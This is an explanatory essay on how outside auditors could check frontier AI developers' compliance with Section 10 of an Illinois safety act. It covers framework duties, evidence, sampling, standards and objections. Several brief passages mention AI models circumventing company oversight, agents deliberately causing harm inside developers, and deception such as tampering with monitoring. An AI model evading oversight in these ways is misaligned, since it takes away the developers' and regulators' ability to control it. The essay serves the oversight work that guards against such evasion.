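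Most of this is model evaluation, so it is better evidence of technical skill than of auditing skill. Auditors may get more practice through a voluntary pledge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The six include all five of the companies most likely to need an Illinois audit. The pledge sets no date for the auditors to finish. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give the auditors practice.

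Finding independent auditors will be harder than finding enough people to do the audits. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Goodfire is close enough to OpenAI that Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The rejected offer does not plainly disqualify Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, as a sale would have.

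Working closely with a developer can also make an evaluator a worse auditor. Chiodo warns that people who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Evaluators may also have to check their own work, because an Illinois auditor must examine whether the developer accurately described its use of outside evaluators. If METR tested a model and later audited its developer, it would be judging the company's summary of METR's own results. The Act does not forbid an evaluator from doing this. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping at least one specialist organisation out of its evaluations so that it can do the audit, but there are so few that the developer would have to decide well before 2028.

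## What the audit examines

The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which sets the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, false statements and redactions. The audit does not cover the rest of the Act, including the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Several law-firm summaries overstate the audit's scope. Akerman, for example, writes that developers must have outsiders audit "their compliance with the Act". The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance only with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The drafters distinguished the two, since the same subsection lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything published under "this Act". Other summaries, such as the one from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, are too narrow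 because they describe an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework, which is only one of the duties in Section 10.

### The duties in Section 10

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The auditor therefore reads the framework to see whether it covers the required subjects, then examines the company's records to see whether it did what it wrote. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

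1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards according to the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
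6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

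A framework that omits one of the ten subjects violates the Act, whatever the company does in practice. Beyond coverage of all ten, the Act requires little. Didech's HB 4705 would have required a plan that describes its subjects "in detail", but the final Act omits those words. One short paragraph on a subject may be enough. A bare statement that the company has excellent procedures probably isn't, since it doesn't describe the company's approach.

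The auditor also checks the yearly review of the framework and the published reasons for any material change. The dates are easy to check, but because developers have 30 days to publish a change, they can release a model under a rule the public has not seen. Suppose a developer relaxes a testing rule on 1 June, releases a model under the relaxed rule on 2 June and publishes the new version on 30 June. It has met the deadline, but the release broke the only rule the public could read that day. The Act does not specify which version applies to the release. Anthropic avoids this problem in its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by promising to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. It issued five versions of that policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a framework changed that often, its auditor would have to match every release to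 the version in force that day.

Some items in a transparency report are easy to check, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company. The summaries of risk assessments take more work. An auditor could compare a summary with the full records and find, for example, that the company ran twelve tests but left out the three on which it did badly. The auditor must also look for missing reports, because a developer owes a new one whenever it releases a substantially modified model. The developer's own framework defines what counts as a substantial modification, so a developer that defines it narrowly will owe fewer reports.

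The regular summaries for the Agency cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter apparently has nothing to send. The auditor can still check whether the framework called for an assessment that quarter, and whether the Agency received a summary of each assessment made.

The auditor gets closest to the model itself when checking compliance with the ban on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, but its own testers have found that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. The auditor has to read the test results to judge the announcement. The ban applies to interviews and blog posts as well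 as documents the Act requires, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. HB 4705 would also have covered omissions. Because the Act's ban does not, a company that says nothing about a bad result faces less legal risk than one that denies it, unless it had to disclose the result in a transparency report.

Finally, the audit examines redactions. A developer may black out part of a published document only when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The auditor sees the unredacted version and can therefore judge whether the explanation is true. For example, public safety would be a much stronger reason to hide the laboratory steps that a model gave to a tester than to hide how often the model gave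 them.

Section 10 also contains the audit requirement, so from the second year the auditor should check whether the developer published the previous report on time. Taken literally, the wording also requires auditors to confirm that the developer was allowed to hire them.

### What falls outside

The auditor does not have to check incident reports (Section 15), disclosure statements and fees (Section 18), or whistleblower protection (Section 20).

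The gap matters most for incidents, because the Agency can't see one that a company never reported. An auditor reading the company's internal records would have a much better chance of finding it.

The audit still covers part of the incident duty through the eighth subject of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to following an incident response plan and analysing whether the law requires it to report each incident. It also commits OpenAI to gathering information on reportable incidents for the authorities "within the required deadlines". If OpenAI used the same wording for Illinois and then reported an incident after five days, it would have broken Section 15 and, arguably, its own framework, so the auditor would have to deal with the late report. If a developer's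 framework described only how its engineers investigate incidents and left out reporting, the audit would not cover the 72-hour deadline.

Whistleblower protection could similarly return to the audit as part of internal governance. Anthropic promises its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its voluntary policy, a prompt investigation and protection from retaliation. The auditor would check those promises if Anthropic repeated them in its Illinois framework, which the Act does not require.

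### Compliance and adequacy

Section 10 does not set a minimum level of safety. The developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. The auditor checks that the developer carried out the review it described, but not whether the review reached the right answer.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows Google to consider what other companies have already released when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. An auditor could confirm that Google made and recorded this comparison, but would not have to decide whether a dangerous model becomes acceptable because another one is already available.

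There is a good case for limiting the audit in this way because experts still dispute how to measure safety, as the NYU Stern Center notes. The developers' own documents reflect this difficulty. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI calls its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, apart from those on AI self-improvement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. If developers struggle to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold, an outside auditor with a few months' access would find it very hard to defend a verdict that a model is safe, but could easily defend a finding that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

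The drawback is that a company can pass by promising little. If a developer promises six weeks of outside testing before every release and once manages only five, it has a departure from its framework to explain. A competitor that promises to test "as appropriate" and spends an afternoon on each model may get a clean report.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, warned that without established standards the audit could become "process for process's sake", according to Akerman. The association wanted the state to study the idea before requiring audits, but its warning is at least as good an argument for adding a safety standard.

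HB 4705 included a minimum safety standard. A developer would have had to write its plan so that, "if successfully implemented, it would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", and could not have used or released a model that posed such a risk. The auditor would have reported on compliance with the plan, unclear wording, redactions and possible false statements. The Attorney General and the courts, not the auditor, would have decided what was unreasonable. Illinois could therefore add a minimum safety standard later without requiring auditors to judge whether models meet it.

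### The company documents

The leading developers already have frameworks they could adapt for Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two, so the auditor would need to know which one counts for the audit.

OpenAI (2026) still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework turns parts of that document into a public statement for regulators. Anthropic likewise keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says it will use for California's law "and other regulatory requirements".

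The Act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act. In its separate voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. An auditor could easily check both promises. But if Anthropic leaves them out of its Illinois framework, it can break them without breaching that framework, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about it.

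Anthropic also promises in the voluntary policy to commission, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It is similar to the Illinois audit, but it covers a document that the Illinois auditor may never have to examine.

OpenAI would have to extend its legal framework before using it in Illinois. The framework's risk processes apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is a model circumventing oversight. The Act's tenth subject covers any catastrophic risk from internal use, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help make a weapon. Google DeepMind briefly describes its approach to misuse by insiders, saying that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls are enough for now.

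### A commitment that can fail and one that cannot

To test a promise, an auditor turns it into a criterion, a statement that is either true or false of each case. Google DeepMind promises a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google compares the model's abilities with the levels at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. A footnote exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

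The criterion could read: *for every new frontier model, Google completed the assessment before anyone outside the company could use the model, or the responsible body had by then approved a low-risk release.* The auditor would need four kinds of evidence:

- a list of the year's new frontier models, taken from release records (a list taken from the assessments would leave out any model that Google forgot to assess);
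- the dated assessment of each model;
- access logs showing when the first outsider used it;
- the record of any decision to allow an exception.

Suppose outside testers started using a model on 2 March, Google finished its assessment on 20 March, and the public got the model on 1 April. The assessment came before the public release but 18 days after the first external use. Google passes if the responsible body had approved the testers' access as low-risk by 2 March, and fails otherwise. An auditor might still have to judge whether a borderline number of testers, such as 900, counts as small. The auditor would also have to ask Google which body is responsible, because the framework doesn't name it.

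OpenAI's section on outside experts, by contrast, begins with "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". OpenAI would be acting consistently with that sentence whether it consulted twenty virologists about a model or nobody, so no record could show an auditor a breach. Google DeepMind qualifies a similar sentence further: "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors". The NYU Stern Center cites a clause of this kind, from a company it does not name, as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit.

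Such a clause might even help a developer pass the audit. The Act requires the company to describe how it approaches using third parties, and "we may consult them" arguably does that. The auditor could then find that the framework covers the subject and that the company followed it. That would leave the auditor to check whether the developer's transparency reports accurately describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

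Most commitments fall between these two. An auditor can often confirm that a company followed a procedure without being able to judge whether the result was good.

| Commitment | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: assess the framework at least every 12 months | Whether OpenAI did so, from the dates |
| OpenAI: encrypt model weights in storage and in transit | Whether the encryption is in place, by inspecting the systems |
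| OpenAI: document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable | Whether the document exists and predates the release, but not whether its reasoning is right |
| OpenAI: apply "appropriate safety margins" | Very little, unless an internal document gives a figure |
| Google DeepMind: analyse the risk when a model reaches an alert threshold | Whether the analysis took place (Google may respond by moving the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable) |
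| Google DeepMind: define and allocate responsibility for risks | Only what internal records show, since the framework names no post or committee |

### The dropped duty to report unclear commitments

Illinois legislators had considered a remedy for vague promises in HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an earlier bill from Didech. It would have required the auditor to report every instance where the developer had not stated its protocol "clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". HB 4705 repeated the requirement almost word for word, but the final Act does not contain it.

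HB 3506 would have required the developer to publish the auditor's report within 90 days, so the public could have read which of the company's promises the auditor found vague. HB 4705 would have required the developer only to keep the report for five years and show it to the Attorney General on request.

This duty would have covered "appropriate safety margins", because those words don't specify what margin OpenAI has promised. It might well not have covered "may solicit", which is clear but commits the company to nothing. A legislature would have to require actual commitments on each subject to address such clauses, and neither bill quite did.

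An auditor under the Act can still point out unclear commitments, and professional auditing standards may give some auditors a reason to. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired has little incentive to volunteer criticism. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. That guidance could recommend that auditors list the commitments they could not test, which would restore much of the lost duty without a new law.

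### The incentive to weaken frameworks before 2028

From 1 January 2028, the Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that fails to comply with its own framework, but there is no penalty for having an unambitious framework. A company could therefore be penalized for breaking any precise promise it makes, and its lawyers have a year to look for places where the text could say "may" instead of "will". They could also move a demanding promise from the legal framework to a voluntary policy, where it would still look good to the public.

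Anthropic has loosened a precise promise before, without any law or outside auditor involved. In 2024 it reviewed its compliance with its own policy and found that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days later than the required three-month interval. It then lengthened the interval to six months, reasonably explaining that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a tight deadline encouraged rushed ones. It also concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility. Under the Act, an auditor might have recorded the three-day delay as a departure from the framework, but the company could still have lawfully changed the interval by publishing its reasons.

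Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, it separated what it planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

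GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions, and called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. A compliance audit would not address Mowshowitz's complaint, because a company that openly weakens a promise and then keeps the weaker one is in compliance.

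The rewrite is poor evidence that the Illinois audit is already causing companies to weaken their frameworks. Anthropic made it in a voluntary document more than four months before Pritzker signed the Act, and gave competition between developers as the reason. Other revisions in 2026 made frameworks stricter. Two months later, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In April, Google DeepMind added a higher security standard and a set of lower capability thresholds meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the revision an improvement overall, but called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on the company's internal judgment.

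Publishing changes makes it somewhat harder for a developer to weaken its framework unnoticed. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its legal framework within 30 days, with its reasons, so anyone will be able to compare the May 2026 version with the one in force in January 2028. But vaguer wording is harder to notice than a deleted promise, and a company could argue that replacing "will" with "aims to" is not a material change.

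OpenAI will soon have to decide how much to promise in each of its safety documents. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this.

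The Illinois auditor will have no duty to check that OpenAI keeps up the monitoring and the documentation if they appear only in its Preparedness Framework. Putting them in its legal framework in precise terms would make the audit far more useful, since switching off the monitoring for a month to free up chips would then be a violation. But OpenAI's lawyers have most reason to advise against that option, because the monitoring costs a fifth of the computing bill.

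## How an auditor can gather evidence and judge it

The Act gives the auditor a broad right to see a developer's records but very little guidance on how to examine them. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet published a standard for checking whether an AI developer follows its safety framework. The first auditors will have to borrow methods from other fields. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed guide so far, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, more than a year before Pritzker signed the Act. It covers voluntary reviews and leaves out the Act's other duties, such as transparency reports, but the steps are much the same as for an audit under the Act.

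### Planning the tests

The auditor first has to decide how to make each promise testable. The simplest option is to grade the promises as written, for example as pass or fail. This is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow, but two auditors might well give different grades to a loosely worded promise.

An auditor can also list the internal controls a developer would need to keep each promise, and then test those controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after the model's release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The auditor can answer yes or no for each one. Homewood and colleagues also describe grading a company's processes on a five-level maturity scale, but they think this probably goes beyond a compliance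 review, which needs only the level that counts as compliance.

An Illinois auditor will almost certainly need a list of controls, because the audit report must include a "detailed assessment" of them. Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write the list before the review. The company knows its systems best, but it could leave out controls it knows are weak. The auditor should therefore compare the list with the framework and add whatever is missing.

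Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a security manager will approve every request to use unreleased model weights before the engineer gets access. The controls might be a system that blocks anyone without an approval, approvals that expire after a week, and a monthly review of the access log.

### Requesting documents

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary or how to settle disputes. A developer could therefore call a request excessive, and the auditor would have to argue for it.

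The contract between the auditor and the developer could set a clearer rule. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers give outside evaluators working inside the company any information they request, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with them. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes to an independent mediator so that the disputes don't delay the audit.

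Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds. The table applies their scheme to the promise about model weights, and the evidence generally becomes more sensitive further down.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could show about access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible for security |
| Procedural | Written procedures, request tickets, approval emails | How approval should work, and which requests have one |
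| Operational | Staff interviews, watching someone do the task | How engineers get access in practice |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools | Who got access, and when |

The paper's "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence. That would be far too little for Illinois, because an organisation chart can't show whether anybody followed a rule. The "more ambitious" version adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, which would be enough for many of the duties in Section 10, such as the yearly review of the framework. The auditor also needs the logs to check the promise about weights, and only the "comprehensive" version includes them.

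### The limits a developer may impose

A developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information or cybersecurity, or to protect national security or public safety. The Act's non-exhaustive list of protocols includes restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, review on the developer's premises, and confidentiality requirements.

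These protocols control how the auditor handles material, but the Act does not allow a developer to withhold it because it is secret. For example, a developer could require the auditor to read the results of a biological weapons test in a locked room, but could not refuse to show them if the auditor needed them to check a public statement about the model.

The security concern is real. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Inspectors in other fields have done serious work under similar restrictions. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. In US patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on that side's computers and leave without a copy. Charnock and colleagues argue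 that working on site can give outsiders deeper access, because a company can show them things that it would not want to expose over the internet.

Still, each restriction has a cost, and the auditor can record it.

| Restriction | How it could weaken the audit | What the auditor could record |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | The team has to compare documents and interviews from memory | Which records it read without notes, and which findings depend on them |
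| No copying or removal | Nobody can recheck a finding if the developer later changes or deletes the record | The date and reference number of each record, and who keeps the original |
| Review on the premises | The team has less time, and the developer can see which files interest it | Days on site, and any refused request for more time |
| Confidentiality | The team may be unable to check a claim with an outside evaluator, or to explain a finding publicly | Whom it could not contact, and whether the report omits anything important |

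A complete ban on notes would do the most damage. Professional standards require accountants to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor from outside the team to understand it, which is impossible without notes. As compromises, Charnock and colleagues mention having a neutral party hold the notes or having lawyers review them before they leave the building. The first seems better for an audit, since a review by the developer's lawyers would show the developer what the auditor had found.

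The Act exempts any audit work papers that reach the Agency or the Attorney General from freedom-of-information requests, so those requests give developers little reason to ban auditors from taking notes. Lawsuits are a bigger worry. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and litigation, and advises companies to consider in advance how legal privilege applies to the audit. Because of that risk, a cautious company lawyer may well prefer an auditor who takes fewer notes.

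The audit report must describe the method and "the nature of the information reviewed", so the auditor can list any restrictions on access there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident at OpenAI, states on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". An Illinois auditor could make a similar statement about access, for example that the team requested 214 documents, received 209, and read 30 of those without being allowed to take notes.

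Brundage and colleagues think that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the withheld evidence would count against the developer. They cite two standards for financial auditors, ISA 705 and AS 3105, but those standards are milder. Under them, an accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without assuming that the missing evidence is unfavorable. An Illinois auditor would report that it could not determine whether the developer had complied with its promise about weights, and explain why. The Attorney General could then argue that the developer had broken the Act by refusing access.

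### Interviewing staff

Employees can tell an auditor how a procedure works when something goes wrong. An engineer might mention that during outages the on-call team uses a shared emergency account, which bypasses the manager's approval. If the account isn't in any written procedure, the auditor would learn of it only by talking to someone, and could then request its log.

The Act guarantees access to "materials", which may not include people, so a developer could hand over documents but refuse interviews. A blanket refusal would be hard to defend, though, because the auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and questioning staff is one of the most common auditing methods.

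A harder problem is that employees may not tell auditors what they know. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons: fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, concern about confidentiality agreements, and pay that depends on the company's success. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, and cite research finding that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management.

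The Act's whistleblower protection covers reports to the Agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to the auditor. The engineer who told the auditor about the emergency account might have to rely on other laws for protection. A developer could reassure staff by promising in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell the auditor, and by keeping managers and company lawyers out of the interviews.

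### Testing records by sampling

Suppose engineers used the unreleased weights 40,000 times in a year. If the approvals and the access log are both in databases, the auditor can use a computer to check all 40,000 uses against the approvals. But a person has to read the records to judge some questions, such as whether the engineer gave a genuine reason for needing the weights. For those, the auditor would read a random sample.

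If 5% of the records deviate from the rule, each record drawn at random has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that 59 records all comply is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%, so an auditor who samples 59 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation. A sample of 58 falls just short of 95%. The size of the full set barely matters once it is large, so 59 records work about as well for 4 million accesses as for 40,000.

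If a sample of 59 accesses contains no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2,000 of the 40,000 accesses (5%) broke the rule, but not that every access followed it. If 1,000 accesses had broken the rule, a sample of 59 would still contain no violations about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a violation when only 1% of records deviate, the auditor would have to read 299 records.

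If the auditor finds one deviation among the 59, the true rate could be nearly 8% at the same level of confidence. To allow for one deviation and still conclude that the rate was below 5%, the auditor would have needed to plan a sample of 93.

This arithmetic depends on the auditor drawing the sample from a complete list. If the developer picks the 59 records, or if the emergency account has a separate log that nobody told the auditor about, the auditor can infer little about the other accesses from the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling logs partly to detect whether a company is withholding or selecting information.

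Sampling works poorly for release decisions because there are so few of them. If a developer made 20 in a year and skipped a promised test before one, the deviation rate would again be 5%. But an auditor who read 10 of the decisions would have a 50% chance of finding the deviation, and would have to read 19 for a 95% chance. It makes more sense to read all 20. Each decision also matters far more than a routine access record, because a single untested release could give millions of people access to a dangerous model.

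A random sample is also unlikely to catch a rare but disastrous event in a large log. If one of the 40,000 accesses was a theft, a sample of 59 would include it about 0.15% of the time. The auditor would do better to search for suspicious patterns, such as very large downloads or access by people who resigned the following week. That search wouldn't measure how often staff break the rule, so a good audit of the log would use both methods.

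### Judging a deviation

An auditor who finds an access record with no approval should first find out what happened. The manager may have approved the request in a chat message and forgotten to fill in the ticket, or the system may have let the engineer in without checking for approval. The record looks the same in both cases, but in the second a control has failed and may have failed for other people too. The auditor should ask the developer for an explanation and then check it, for instance by looking at the date of the chat message.

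The auditor also has to judge whether the deviation is material, a word the Act does not define. Accountants usually consider whether a problem would affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. By that test, one late ticket for an engineer who clearly needed the weights would probably not be material. A system that let anyone in for three months would be material, even if no outsider took advantage of it. Small deviations can also be material together, for example if 30 late tickets all come from one manager who approves requests without reading them.

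Auditors may pass a developer that broke its rules or fault one that followed them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the developer a formal chance to correct factual errors, without letting it influence the conclusions.

### The standards an auditor could follow

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which are of limited use for checking who used a set of model weights. The legislature probably meant something broader, and several existing standards could be used instead.

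The closest existing standards for these audits are attestation standards, under which an accountant gives a conclusion about something other than a set of accounts, measured against stated criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has attestation standards that cover compliance with laws, and the main international standard is ISAE 3000. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 suits AI because it was designed for subjects that don't fit neatly into financial auditing.

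ISAE 3000 allows two assurance levels. For limited assurance, an auditor might read the access policy, question the security manager and conclude that nothing suggested the developer had broken the rule. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also test the system and a sample of records, and could conclude that the developer had complied in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is stronger, but it still leaves some chance of error.

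The Act does not specify a level of assurance, whereas European law requires reasonable assurance in audits of the largest online platforms. For an accountant, the American Institute's standards would largely determine the level, because they do not permit a limited-assurance review of compliance with a law. An auditor who isn't an accountant has more freedom. Limited assurance looks too weak for either kind of auditor, because the Act calls for a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied" and a detailed assessment of its controls.

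Attestation standards also require suitable criteria, clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards would not qualify without further detail. The accountant would have to get a definition of "appropriate" from the developer, or exclude the promise from the conclusion and disclose the exclusion.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and regular reviews a company uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for these systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show that a developer had an orderly system, but not that it had kept its promise about model weights. ISO 19011, which covers how to audit any management system, would be more useful to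 an Illinois auditor because it includes planning, interviewing and sampling.

Most standards written specifically for frontier AI are about evaluating models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated tests of models. The industry's guide, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), describes how outsiders can help confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An Illinois auditor could use all three to judge whether a promised evaluation was done well, but they don't explain how to audit a company's compliance.

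Brundage and colleagues come closer with their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine tests of models with checks on the company. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment |
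| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

AAL-1 would not be enough for Illinois, because a compliance auditor must look for gaps between a company's documents and its practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields would not call such a short engagement an audit. AAL-2 fits much better, because the auditor would examine decision records, interview staff across the company and rely mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. One of the paper's sample conclusions at this level is that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. An Illinois auditor could skip much of the model testing that AAL-2 includes, which might reduce the cost.

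AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 would relax that assumption, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it might not be feasible until early 2027, and then only with significant investment. An auditor in 2028 could reasonably aim for AAL-2 and state in the report that the audit would probably not have detected a determined fraud.

### NetChoice's objection

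NetChoice, a technology trade association, told an Illinois House committee that the audit requirement was an "impossible compliance burden". In NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (26 May 2026), Amy Bos argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models, so companies would be unable to comply and would risk penalties of up to $3 million. She asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or to commission a study first and delay the requirement until those standards, auditors and methods existed.

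She was right that standards were missing. No standards body had written one for this kind of audit, and the bill did not make anyone responsible for writing one. Independent researchers had described the wider field similarly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called the checking of AI systems fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, described the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent". Without a common standard, one auditor may read 59 records and another 10, and both may say their work was consistent with best practice.

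The Act requires an audit of compliance with Section 10, whereas Bos treated it as an audit of "frontier model safety". The lack of agreed standards would be a very serious problem for a safety audit, but it doesn't make a compliance audit impossible. Accountants have long had standards for checking whether an organisation followed a set of rules, and an auditor can apply them to a rule about model weights. Homewood and colleagues had also published a method for safety frameworks a year before the testimony. According to the NYU Stern Center, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, so they probably thought they could comply.

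Bos also objected to vague terms, asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and how anyone could measure a child's "severe emotional distress", which was part of the definition of child safety risk. These are fair questions about Didech's HB 4705, which contains both "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "child safety risk". The enacted Act contains neither term, so auditors won't have to interpret them.

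Bos criticised a third phrase, "no meaningful human oversight", which remains in the Act. She wondered whether a person would have to review every decision a model made, or every tenth one, and the Act does not specify. But the phrase is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the auditor does not have to certify that any model is under meaningful oversight. The vagueness matters mainly in borderline cases, such as whether a developer should have treated possible cyberattacks by a loosely supervised model as a catastrophic risk and included them in a transparency report.

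### What voluntary reviews have examined

Outsiders have had little practice auditing frontier developers from the inside. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised compliance reviews of their safety frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. But most outside work has been remote testing of models. Several reviews in 2026 went much further, although none was a compliance audit.

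For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also reviewed non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) would deliberately cause harm inside those companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Similarly, an Illinois developer may redact the published audit report but not write its conclusions.

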